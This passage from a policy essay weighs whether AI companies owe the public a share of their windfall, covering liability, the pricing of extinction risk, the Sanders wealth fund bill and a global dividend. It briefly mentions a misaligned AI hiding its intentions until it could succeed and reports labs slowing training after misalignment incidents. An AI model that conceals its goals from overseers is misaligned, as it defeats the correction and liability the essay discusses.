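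Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. Their best guess in October was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

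If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards improve too. About two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

People in the industry are also acting as if the danger were serious. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. Some researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to slow development generally. Cotra also says the science of this risk is at an early stage, with no settled way to measure whether a model might try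 to escape human control.

So the nurse can show that informed people take the danger seriously, but not how large it is. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, puts the current risk of extinction in double-digit percentages, far above anything in METR's reviews. Häggström also argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. That seems fair, since developers have most of the evidence.

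### Three reasons to pay

A company could pay people for a risk it imposes on them in three ways. It could pay damages after a loss, which is all that the Price-Anderson Act provides. It could pay people for being exposed to the chance of a loss, which it would owe even if nothing went wrong, much as a miner earns extra wages for dangerous work and keeps them after retiring in good health. It could also offer a share of the gains as a term on which people could fairly accept the risk, much as someone who risks their savings in a business expects part of the profits.

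A company earns a windfall from transformative AI only if things go well, so the windfall cannot serve as damages for a catastrophe. It can compensate people for their exposure to the risk or give them a share of the gains.

Compensation for imposed risk depends on the size of the risk, not on profit. If two companies impose the same risk and one fails, both owe the same amount to the people they exposed, but only the successful company can pay. A compensation pool like the nuclear industry's would solve this if every developer had to contribute while it was imposing the risk. A share of the gains depends on profit, so only a successful company owes it. A windfall clause fits the idea of sharing gains much better, because its payments rise with profit regardless of how dangerous the company's work was.

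### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Damages might still protect the nurse by making companies more careful. In his Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, compares building the most advanced AI to blasting rock or keeping a tiger. The law holds people who blast rock or keep tigers strictly liable, so they must pay for injuries even if they took every reasonable precaution. AI developers currently have more protection. Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that victims must generally prove negligence and that the law tightly limits punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish or deter.

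Strict liability would not be enough for the largest disasters. If an AI system killed a million people, compensation at $10 million each would be $10 trillion, about nine times what Anthropic is worth. The company would go bankrupt long before paying that, and another million deaths would cost its shareholders nothing more. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters like this, and proposes collecting the money earlier. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the disaster the company had risked. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make the amount developers expect to pay roughly match the harm they expect to cause.

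Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and the company would be unable to pay any of the damages. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, a smaller accident with the same cause. If a court adds $10 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the company expects to pay 1% of that, or $100 million. This gives it a reason to spend up to $100 million on removing the danger. A large developer could survive the penalty.

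If the disaster is human extinction, with the same probabilities and eight billion deaths, the expected harm is $800 billion and the penalty for one near miss would have to be $80 trillion, more than two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. No company could pay that either. Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026), but no insurer could cover $80 trillion.

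Some disasters may also come without a near miss, a weakness Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. Courts would have nothing to punish beforehand if a misaligned system hid its intentions until it could succeed. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, but judging by these figures, liability would need a good deal of help from regulators to address extinction risk.

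Where the proposal works, it makes the nurse safer but does little for her finances, because punitive damages normally go to whoever was hurt in the near miss.

### The price of a 1% risk

Calculating what a company might owe for exposing people to a small risk of death requires putting a price on that risk. Economists usually derive the price from people's choices. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 to accept an added 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they receive $10 million in total, and one of them can be expected to die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. American government agencies use figures of about that size or higher.

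At that price, a 1% chance of death costs $100,000. If an AI company exposes all eight billion people to that risk, the total is $800 trillion, or nearly seven times annual world output. The table shows the total for different levels of risk. It also shows how long a company with annual profits of 2% of world output, about $2.34 trillion, would take to pay each total using all its profits.

| Chance that everyone dies | Cost per person | Total cost | Time needed to pay |
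| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $800 trillion | 342 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $80 trillion | 34 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $80 billion | 12 days |

If the risk is anywhere near 1%, no windfall could compensate people for it, so the company would have to make its AI safer or give people something worth far more than its profits. One year's entire profit would compensate people for a risk of only about 1 in 34,000. A promise made in advance would have to be larger, because the company might never earn a windfall. If it had a one in ten chance of success, a promise worth $10 to each person today would have to pay each of them about $100 on success.

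The $800 trillion is a measure of how bad the risk is, however, not a debt that anyone could collect. The people exposed to the risk include the company's own shareholders and customers. The figure also applies a price for very small risks to a much larger one. Someone who takes $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might well refuse $100,000 for a 1 in 100 chance, and would certainly not sell their life for $10 million. Finally, the figure leaves out benefits. If AI medicine reduced the nurse's chance of an early death by two percentage points, she might reasonably accept a 1% risk without payment.

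Using $10 million for everyone is also controversial. People in poorer countries can pay less for safety, so economists often use lower values there. The $10 million figure is about 111 times the average American's annual income. If every country valued a life at 111 years of its average income, a 1% risk would cost $130 trillion worldwide, still a little more than the world produces in a year. In Malawi, where output per person is around $600 a year, this would value a life at about $67,000 and the nurse's exposure at about $670.

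Such a figure makes sense for a health ministry in Malawi, which would soon have nothing left for other patients if it spent $10 million to save one life. But here a foreign company is deciding what it may do to her, and the lower figure mostly reflects how little money she has. If companies compensated people according to their incomes, the poor would be the cheapest to endanger. An equal price seems fairer when someone else imposes the risk for profit, though it makes full compensation even less affordable.

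### Terms that people could accept

The best-known argument that AI's risks justify sharing its benefits avoids putting a price on life. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She still bears a share of the risk from superintelligence, so they think fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them. The principle matters most when full compensation afterwards would be impossible, for instance because the victim would be dead.

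Bostrom and colleagues derive this from fairness norms that many people already hold, but they don't defend the norms. Writers on the ethics of risk have done more to defend them. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reviews the conditions that make it worse to expose someone to a danger: the possible harm is great, the person has not consented, somebody else stands to gain, and the one who gains also makes the decision. A company that builds dangerous AI for its own profit meets all four. Knutsson also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, although good enough reasons can override it.

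Whether a risk is justified also depends on its purpose. Knutsson thinks it is right to drive a badly injured person to hospital a little faster than usual, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but wrong to endanger them merely to make someone's pleasure more intense. By that reasoning, a company can more easily justify a small risk if the gains will cure the sick and feed the hungry than if they will make its shareholders even richer.

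Nozick, who rejected most redistribution, asks in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* why people shouldn't be free to do whatever they like to others as long as they pay for the harm. One of his answers is that nobody can compensate the dead. Another is that people would live in fear of assault even if they knew they would receive compensation for it. He also argues that compensation alone divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a company would gain $1,000 by exposing the nurse to a risk, and $100 would leave her exactly as well off as before. If the company may expose her without asking and pay her $100, it keeps $900. If it needed her consent first, she could hold out for part of the $900. This is a good reason to think she is due a share of the gains as well as payment for exposure.

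Nozick did not want to ban every risk, since even driving endangers other people. He thought a community may forbid a risky activity if it compensates those whom the ban seriously disadvantages, such as someone with epilepsy who may no longer drive. But he thought it owes nothing to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on others. A developer whose model had a one in a million chance of killing everyone might compare itself to the driver. If the chance were 1%, deploying the model would be like playing Russian roulette on everyone with a hundred-chamber revolver, and offering people a share of the profits would not give the developer the right to impose that risk.

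Häggström makes the same point with a hypothetical taxi ride. The driver asks his three passengers whether he should try to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström adds that the driver at least asked, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people they may be endangering. Their risks also accumulate. If each new model had a 2% chance of ending humanity, the odds of surviving 35 releases would be slightly worse than even.

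However, nobody can ask eight billion people for consent as a doctor asks a patient, and if each of them could refuse, one refusal would stop any large project. Häggström therefore calls for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The nurse would still have no say in an American election, although its result might affect how much danger she faces. Even American voters would lack much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but people can't give informed consent to a risk if they aren't allowed to see the evidence for it.

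If actual consent cannot be obtained, the next best thing may be terms that everyone would have good reason to accept. Hansson's test is that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Giving people a share of the windfall would help AI companies pass this test, as long as the companies had also made the risk as small as they reasonably could. This share would be owed to everyone alive during the dangerous period, since they all face the danger.

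### Whether payment could increase the danger

A promise to pay the nurse later might never benefit her, because she could die in the catastrophe, or of something else before any windfall arrives. A company could partly meet this objection by giving her a claim now that she could sell or leave to her children. That would properly count as payment for exposure, because she would hold something of value while she was at risk. It would do nothing for the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

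A company that pays may also come to think it has bought permission. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, published in 2000, Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy. This continued after the fine ended. AI companies might similarly treat a small annual levy as the price of taking risks. The law can reduce this danger by keeping safety rules separate from payment. Reactor owners must meet federal safety standards however much insurance they carry, and the nurse could accept a share of AI profits without giving up her right to object to how a company earns them.

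It would be harder to prevent the money from changing what people want. Suppose the nurse expects $122 a year once the windfall arrives, her equal share of $1 trillion, and that a one-year delay would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, the delay is worth $10,000 to her, so she should favour it. But if she values her safety at the $67,000 that her income suggests, the delay is worth only $67, less than the $122 she would lose, and she does better by hurrying. A global payment could therefore lead the people who most need the money to support haste. In the racing model of Bova and colleagues, sharing makes companies less hasty, so the overall effect on safety is uncertain. The public would have less reason to rush if payments began before the windfall, with every developer contributing while the danger lasted.

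### Risks that people impose on each other

Many dangerous activities create no duty to compensate people who are endangered but not harmed. Drivers kill more than a million people a year, yet they don't pay the people they pass safely. An AI company could argue that its work is similar, since its products make life better for almost everyone.

The legal scholar George Fletcher explained in 1972 that driving is different because drivers expose each other to roughly equal risks, so nobody gains at anyone else's expense. But a pilot endangers people on the ground, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot. Fletcher thought this was why the law made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground even if they had not been careless. The nurse is like someone on the ground, because she poses no danger to an AI company or its shareholders.

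She could still be obliged to tolerate some risk from the company if its work brought her large benefits. People accept the risks of power lines and chemical plants partly because they use the electricity and medicines. If AI made good health care cheap in Malawi, that could be worth more to her than any dividend, and the company might owe her nothing further for a small risk. But those benefits have to reach the people who bear the risk. Someone without electricity or internet access may get very few of them while facing the same chance of dying as Anthropic's founders.

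The argument also applies outside AI. If imposed risk gives the nurse a claim, she presumably also has one against laboratories that experiment with dangerous viruses and against large emitters of greenhouse gases. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle is this broad, but warn that charging innovators for the dangers they create without crediting them for the benefits they give away could leave them with worse incentives than doing neither.

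## Public wealth funds that would own shares in AI companies

Even if shared knowledge, luck or imposed risk gives people a claim on AI profits, that doesn't determine how much they are owed. An elected legislature could set the amount by law. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, asked the US Congress to put half the shares of every large AI company into a public wealth fund, which would hold assets for the public and use the returns for citizens. OpenAI has also proposed such a fund, and the Trump administration has discussed one, but both have in mind far fewer shares.

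### What the Sanders bill would take

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on June 18, 2026. The bill would make AI companies pay a tax in shares, by issuing new ones to the Treasury until it held 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, in the same mix of share classes as the existing ones. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

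The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Nvidia would therefore have to pay, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the public would still get a share if most of the windfall went to chip makers. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the fund would take half of only that business.

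The Windfall Clause has a substantial effect only on profits above 1% of world output, but under this bill a company that is losing money, as OpenAI is, could owe half its shares. Sanders intended this, saying in a Senate speech quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* that he was taxing the companies' stock because it is "far more valuable" than their profits.

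A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists provided by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, and they would have to wait five years after leaving before working for one.

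The commission would also appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not profit. The fund's directors could pursue these goals even at the expense of the company and its other owners. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders but could not force one through. Founders could not use special stock to outvote the fund, since it would receive half of every class of shares. The share of votes that Anthropic's founders control would fall from 50.1% to about 25%.

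### Where the dividend would come from

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. This is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million residents.

The source of the cash is less clear. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mostly from dividends. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Nvidia and Alphabet together earned about $252 billion after tax in their latest financial years, and OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money. The commission could choose to sell some shares, but the fund would then have fewer shares to earn later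 dividends.

The payments wouldn't be automatic either. The bill would let Congress spend up to about 5% of the fund's value each year and decide how much went on cheques and how much on health care, education or housing.

Sanders's office also claims that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. This is misleading, because the fund would own half the shares and so would bear half of any fall in their value. If prices halved, the fund would be worth $3.5 trillion and a 5% dividend would be about $510 per person. Taxpayers could not lose money they had put in, however, because the government would have paid nothing for the shares and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company.

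### The grounds that Sanders offers

The Senate bill is based on the principle that the public should share in the wealth a public resource generates. Sanders counts AI as a public resource because its value comes from humanity's collective intelligence. The bill also accuses a few "oligarchs" of having "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists and scientists. In his office's statement, Sanders adds that AI threatens jobs, privacy and mental health, and that Americans must be able to slow it down.

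These grounds justify different remedies. If AI companies stole creative work, they owe compensation to the people who made it, and an equal payment to every American would be a poor way to provide it. The argument from collective knowledge covers more people, but it doesn't justify 50% over any other figure, and it would include the nurse in Malawi, who gets nothing from the bill. The tax would also cut the OpenAI Foundation's share of OpenAI from 26% to 13%, moving wealth from a charity for all of humanity to a fund for Americans.

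The argument about danger supports giving the commission votes more than it supports sharing profits. This probably best explains the 50% figure, since half the votes is the smallest stake that lets the commission block any majority decision. If the only aim were to share profits, non-voting shares would be enough.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration

The other American proposals are much smaller and mostly voluntary.

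| Proposal | Size | Who would pay | Trigger | Compulsory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders | 50% of shares | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI sales | Reaching that level of sales | Yes |
| OpenAI | 5% of shares | Leading American AI developers | An agreement that includes the other developers | No |
| Trump administration | 1% to 5% of shares discussed | Large AI companies | A deal with the government | No |
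| Anthropic | No amount | AI companies or taxpayers, depending on the option | Rising unemployment | Yes, if it took the form of a tax |

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. It would invest in both AI developers and companies that use AI, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50%.

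By July Altman was suggesting that every leading American developer contribute a 5% stake. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* valued OpenAI's stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is now seeking, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $183 per American. A 5% annual dividend on that amount would pay each American about $9 a year.

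President Trump told reporters in June that a public stake would be "almost" a partnership with the American public, as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports. Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said Trump would rather give people a stake than hand out cash.

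The Sanders bill overstates Anthropic's position by citing it as a supporter of the idea. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed sovereign wealth funds among policies that "merit further study". Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) tied recommendations to how much unemployment AI causes. In a scenario with 5% unemployment, more people would qualify for investment accounts, which could hold a wider range of assets. Gizmodo's *What happens if AI causes 25% unemployment?* notes that AI sovereign wealth funds appear only among the options for the worst case, which Anthropic is researching but does not yet advocate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further on taxes, arguing that governments may need to tax AI companies or capital gains to pay for a basic income (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*,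 2026).

None of this has become policy. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that there was no timeline for a voluntary agreement, and no AI developer seems to have handed over any shares since.

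### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Both Sanders and Altman take the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. Alaskans voted to create it in 1976, when oil from state-owned land was about to make the state rich. The state puts at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the fund and invests the money around the world in shares, bonds and property. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an equal dividend each year.

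The best-known worry about such payments is that people will stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. A study of crime in Anchorage by Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that police dealt with about 10% more substance abuse incidents and 8% fewer property crimes in the four weeks after the payment. These results come from payments of one or two thousand dollars, so they provide little evidence about the effects of an income large enough to live on.

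Alaska's experience is less encouraging about whether a legislature will keep paying a dividend. The state followed a formula for decades, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the payment each year. The amount has since varied widely. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the Sanders bill's own findings.

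According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion. The state withdraws roughly 5% each year, which would be about $6,000 for each of its roughly 740,000 residents. But most of that money pays for public services, so residents received $1,000 each. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would face the same choice between payments and public services every year, so the bill's promised $1,000 is close to the most that Americans could expect from a fund of that size.

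Oil also differs from AI shares in ways that matter for justice. Alaska owned the land before anyone drilled, and oil companies agreed to pay royalties as a condition of drilling. They never owned the state's part of the oil. AI companies built their businesses without that condition, and a statute that calls AI a public resource doesn't change what investors were told when they bought their shares.

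### How much AI would have to earn

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI must become before it could pay for a large transfer to everyone. The test case is $12,000 a year for each American adult, which is 11% of GDP. The required productivity, compared with automation before AI, is:

*γ*\* = ( *b* / [*Θ* (1 − *c*) *α*^(1−*ρ*) *A*^*ρ* *κ*^*ρ*] )^*σ*

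Here *b* is the transfer as a share of GDP, *Θ* is the share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership, and *c* is the part of that income spent on running costs and safety. The share of tasks that machines can do is *α*, general productivity is *A*, and the amount of capital relative to output is *κ*. Nayebi sets *σ*, which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 0.66, and *ρ* equals 1 − 1/*σ*.

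If *c* is 60% and the public captures 14.5%, roughly the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits, AI would have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive. If the public captured a third, the figure would fall to 3.2. Nayebi mainly concludes that moving from low to moderate capture helps a lot, and that going on to full nationalisation adds less.

The table applies the formula to the two share proposals, assuming the fund owns 5% or 50% of all AI income after tax. The last column gives the AI income the transfer would require, which is *b* divided by *Θ*(1 − *c*).

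| Public claim | Share of AI income captured | Productivity needed | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current corporate tax | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% |
| Tax plus 5% of shares | 19% | 4.7 times | 146% |
| One-third benchmark | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| Tax plus 50% of shares | 57% | 2.3 times | 48% |
| Everything | 100% | 1.6 times | 28% |

The first two rows are impossible because AI income is part of GDP in Nayebi's model and can't exceed 100% of it. At current tax rates, the public would receive 5.8 cents of each dollar of AI income after costs, so AI income would have to be nearly twice GDP to fund the transfer. On these assumptions, no improvement in AI could pay for the transfer until the public captured at least 27.5%. Public capture therefore matters even more than Nayebi suggests, and a 5% stake would not be enough.

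A transfer the size of Sanders's dividend is much easier to fund, because $350 billion is about 1.1% of GDP. Current taxes on AI income would cover it once that income reached about 19% of GDP, if Congress spent all the revenue on the dividend. If a public fund also owned half the shares in AI companies, AI income of about 5% of GDP would be enough.

All these figures make the share proposals look better than they are, because much of the income from AI will go to companies that use it rather than to those that sell it. Monopolies also have an unexpected advantage in Nayebi's model, since their larger profits are easier to tax. Nayebi warns against treating this as an argument for monopolies, because concentrated markets also keep new competitors out and leave governments and users dependent on a few suppliers.

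### Why a legislature might decide

When a company shares its profits voluntarily, its directors, who answer to shareholders, choose the amount and the recipients. If Congress makes these choices instead, voters can replace members who set the amount too high or spend the money badly. Philosophical arguments for sharing are compatible with a wide range of amounts, and an elected body has a better claim to choose one than the company that has to pay.

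A law can also bind companies that would rather not share. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, Altman's plan would take shares from Google, Meta and Anthropic, none of which had indicated they would join. Altman cannot force them to, so if a 5% contribution is fair only when every competitor makes it, that is an argument for making it compulsory.

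American opinion on the idea depends on how pollsters ask about it. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), half of the respondents read that a senator had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% supported this strongly or somewhat. The other half read the same question with Sanders named as the senator, and 64% supported it. Among Republicans, 48% supported this version. The question offered no "don't know" option and mentioned no drawbacks.

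In a July CNBC poll about government ownership stakes in companies generally, 49% called such stakes inappropriate, 19% called them appropriate and 32% were undecided, according to AllMind. People evidently like the phrase "owned by the American public" better than ownership by the US government, although in practice government appointees would run the fund. When Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* let people choose any of seven policies, 39.9% chose a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to everyone, making it the most popular option but still well below 69%.

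Even if a large majority supported the tax, that would not make it just. Most voters would gain from it and relatively few would pay much, which is a reason to check the objections carefully.

### Whether the tax is a seizure

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The US Constitution bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, but taxes do not normally count as takings. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax on AI activity, and a court would have to decide whether a charge of half a company, payable only in its shares, is one.

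Apart from its voting rights, the fund's stake would work much like a higher tax on profits. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits. If it also received half of the rest, its total share would be 60.5%. Someone who accepts profit taxes in general can still object that 60.5% is too high, but can't easily argue that the stake violates property rights if the 21% tax doesn't.

The better objection is that the tax would upset investors' expectations. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 in November would lose the same proportion of their holding as a founder who paid almost nothing. Pension savers who own Nvidia shares would lose that proportion too.

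Congress could meet most of this objection by taking a share only of future growth. Suppose the fund received a warrant for half of any increase in Anthropic's value above $1.1 trillion. If the company's value never rose above that level, shareholders would lose nothing. If it reached $20 trillion, the fund would get about $9.5 trillion. Unlike the Sanders bill, this would be a tax on windfalls, but it would provide no dividend now and no votes.

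### A regulator that owns half the industry

A government that owns shares in AI companies makes money when they grow and may lose money when it restrains them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial incentive to help such companies grow. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) says the government would have an interest of its own when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. OpenAI's offer of a stake became public days after Washington had delayed the release of one of its models.

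A $7 trillion fund would also give voters a financial reason to oppose rules that lower the value of AI companies. If stricter safety rules cut that value by 10%, each American's dividend would fall by about $100 a year. People might accept the loss for the sake of safety, but politicians would hear complaints.

Sanders can reply that the government already gains from AI companies through taxes, and that his commission would be separate from the agencies that regulate them. The commission's goals include public safety, it would have to publish its votes, and it could slow a company down as a shareholder. This reply is reasonable for the commission, but it doesn't remove the pressure on Congress, which passes the safety laws and would also spend the dividend. A deal between the White House and a single company would be worse, because it need not involve an independent body, and the company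 might offer shares in the hope of lighter regulation.

Drawing on a survey of economists, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also warns that governments that own companies tend to protect jobs and plants that should be cut, and to keep failing firms alive. The Sanders bill's ban on using the fund for bailouts would help a little, though Congress could still pay for them with other money. Federal stakes can pay off, at least for a while. AllMind reports that the government's $8.9 billion stake in the chip maker Intel has grown to $42 billion, but the gain also gives the government a reason to favour Intel over its competitors.

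### Investment, capital flight and a fund with one industry in it

Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad. Under the Sanders bill, if a foreign company took over an American AI company, the tax would generally still apply when the old shareholders held more than half of the buyer, or when its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. These rules would make it hard for an existing company such as OpenAI to avoid the tax by moving its headquarters abroad, but they wouldn't stop investors from backing new companies in other countries.

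The bill has a more specific flaw that would discourage investment at home. Whenever a company later issued shares, to investors or to its own staff, it would have to give the fund the same number for free, even though Sanders calls the tax one-time. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the fund owns half. The company sells $10 billion of new shares and is now worth $110 billion. The fund's half rises to $55 billion and the new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. Those owners would break even only if the $10 billion investment added $20 billion to the company's value.

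Under Cary Brown's scheme, the state would share the cost of each investment as well as the return, whereas Sanders's fund would take half the return and pay none of the cost. This would do the most harm to a company like OpenAI, which depends on outside money, and the least to Nvidia, which can invest out of its profits. Congress could fix this by making the fund pay for its new shares, or by letting the fund's stake shrink when a company raises money.

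Finally, the fund would own only AI companies, while Alaska spreads its oil money across the world's markets. This makes the fund a plainly worse way to save, since one crash could wipe out most of the dividend, but it has some merit as insurance. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe the danger that people with little savings when AI takes their jobs would be unable to support themselves afterwards. AI shares would probably be worth most if that happened, and if AI fell short of expectations, those people would still have their wages.

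The insurance works only if the profits go to the companies in the fund. If competition kept AI cheap, the gains might go to the hospitals, banks and farms that used it, and the fund would not receive them. OpenAI's version handles this better because it would also hold shares in companies that use AI. The Sanders fund could diversify in a similar way by gradually selling AI shares to buy others, but each sale would give up some of the votes that Sanders wants the fund to have.

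## A dividend paid to everyone in the world

The funds that Sanders and OpenAI propose would pay Americans, so the nurse in Malawi would get nothing. A global dividend would include her, because it would regularly pay every person in the world an equal amount from a common fund. The best-known plan for one comes from the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that grew out of work on the Windfall Clause.

### A fund that would belong to humanity

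O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a company signing the Clause could pay a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, but they did not design the trust. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, began designing it because it expected AI to cause mass unemployment in countries that could not afford to support the unemployed. Under the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, everyone born on earth would have a right to a share of the fund. The fund would pay out its income, first to the most economically vulnerable people and eventually as an income floor for everyone.

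A global dividend would need a legal body to hold the money. An early project summary, the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, lists as options a Guernsey trust, a Swiss association, companies limited by guarantee in Gibraltar or Singapore, and a waqf, which is a perpetual endowment under Islamic law. The choice matters to recipients because beneficiaries of a trust can normally take the trustees to court, while an association or a company answers mainly to its members.

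In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Trust, wants each person to hold a formal and lasting claim on the fund. The paper contrasts Alaska, where the state can cut the dividend in a bad year, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. The tribe pays each member $3,000 to $6,000 from casino revenue twice a year, and tribal law protects the payments. Children's shares stay in trust until adulthood. But the tribe has its own government to make and enforce that law, and nobody has comparable authority over the whole world.

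To make a claim last, it may also be necessary to stop its owner from selling it. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and didn't understand what they had, so they sold the vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became extremely rich. If the nurse could sell her claim on a future AI windfall, she might do the same.

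### Where the money would come from

Yelizarova considers several sources of money and finds a weakness in each:

- A new Windfall Clause would need tighter definitions and stronger enforcement, because a company can hide or reinvest its profits to stay below the threshold.
- Shares in AI companies would be harder to evade, but the fund would need to get them early, before anyone knows whether developers, chip makers, cloud providers or companies that use AI will earn the most.
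- AI developers could make customers who replace much of their workforce pay into the fund as a condition of access. This requires the developers to cooperate, since customers could otherwise move to one that charged nothing.
- Governments could tax AI profits and pass on part of the revenue, if they could agree to do it.

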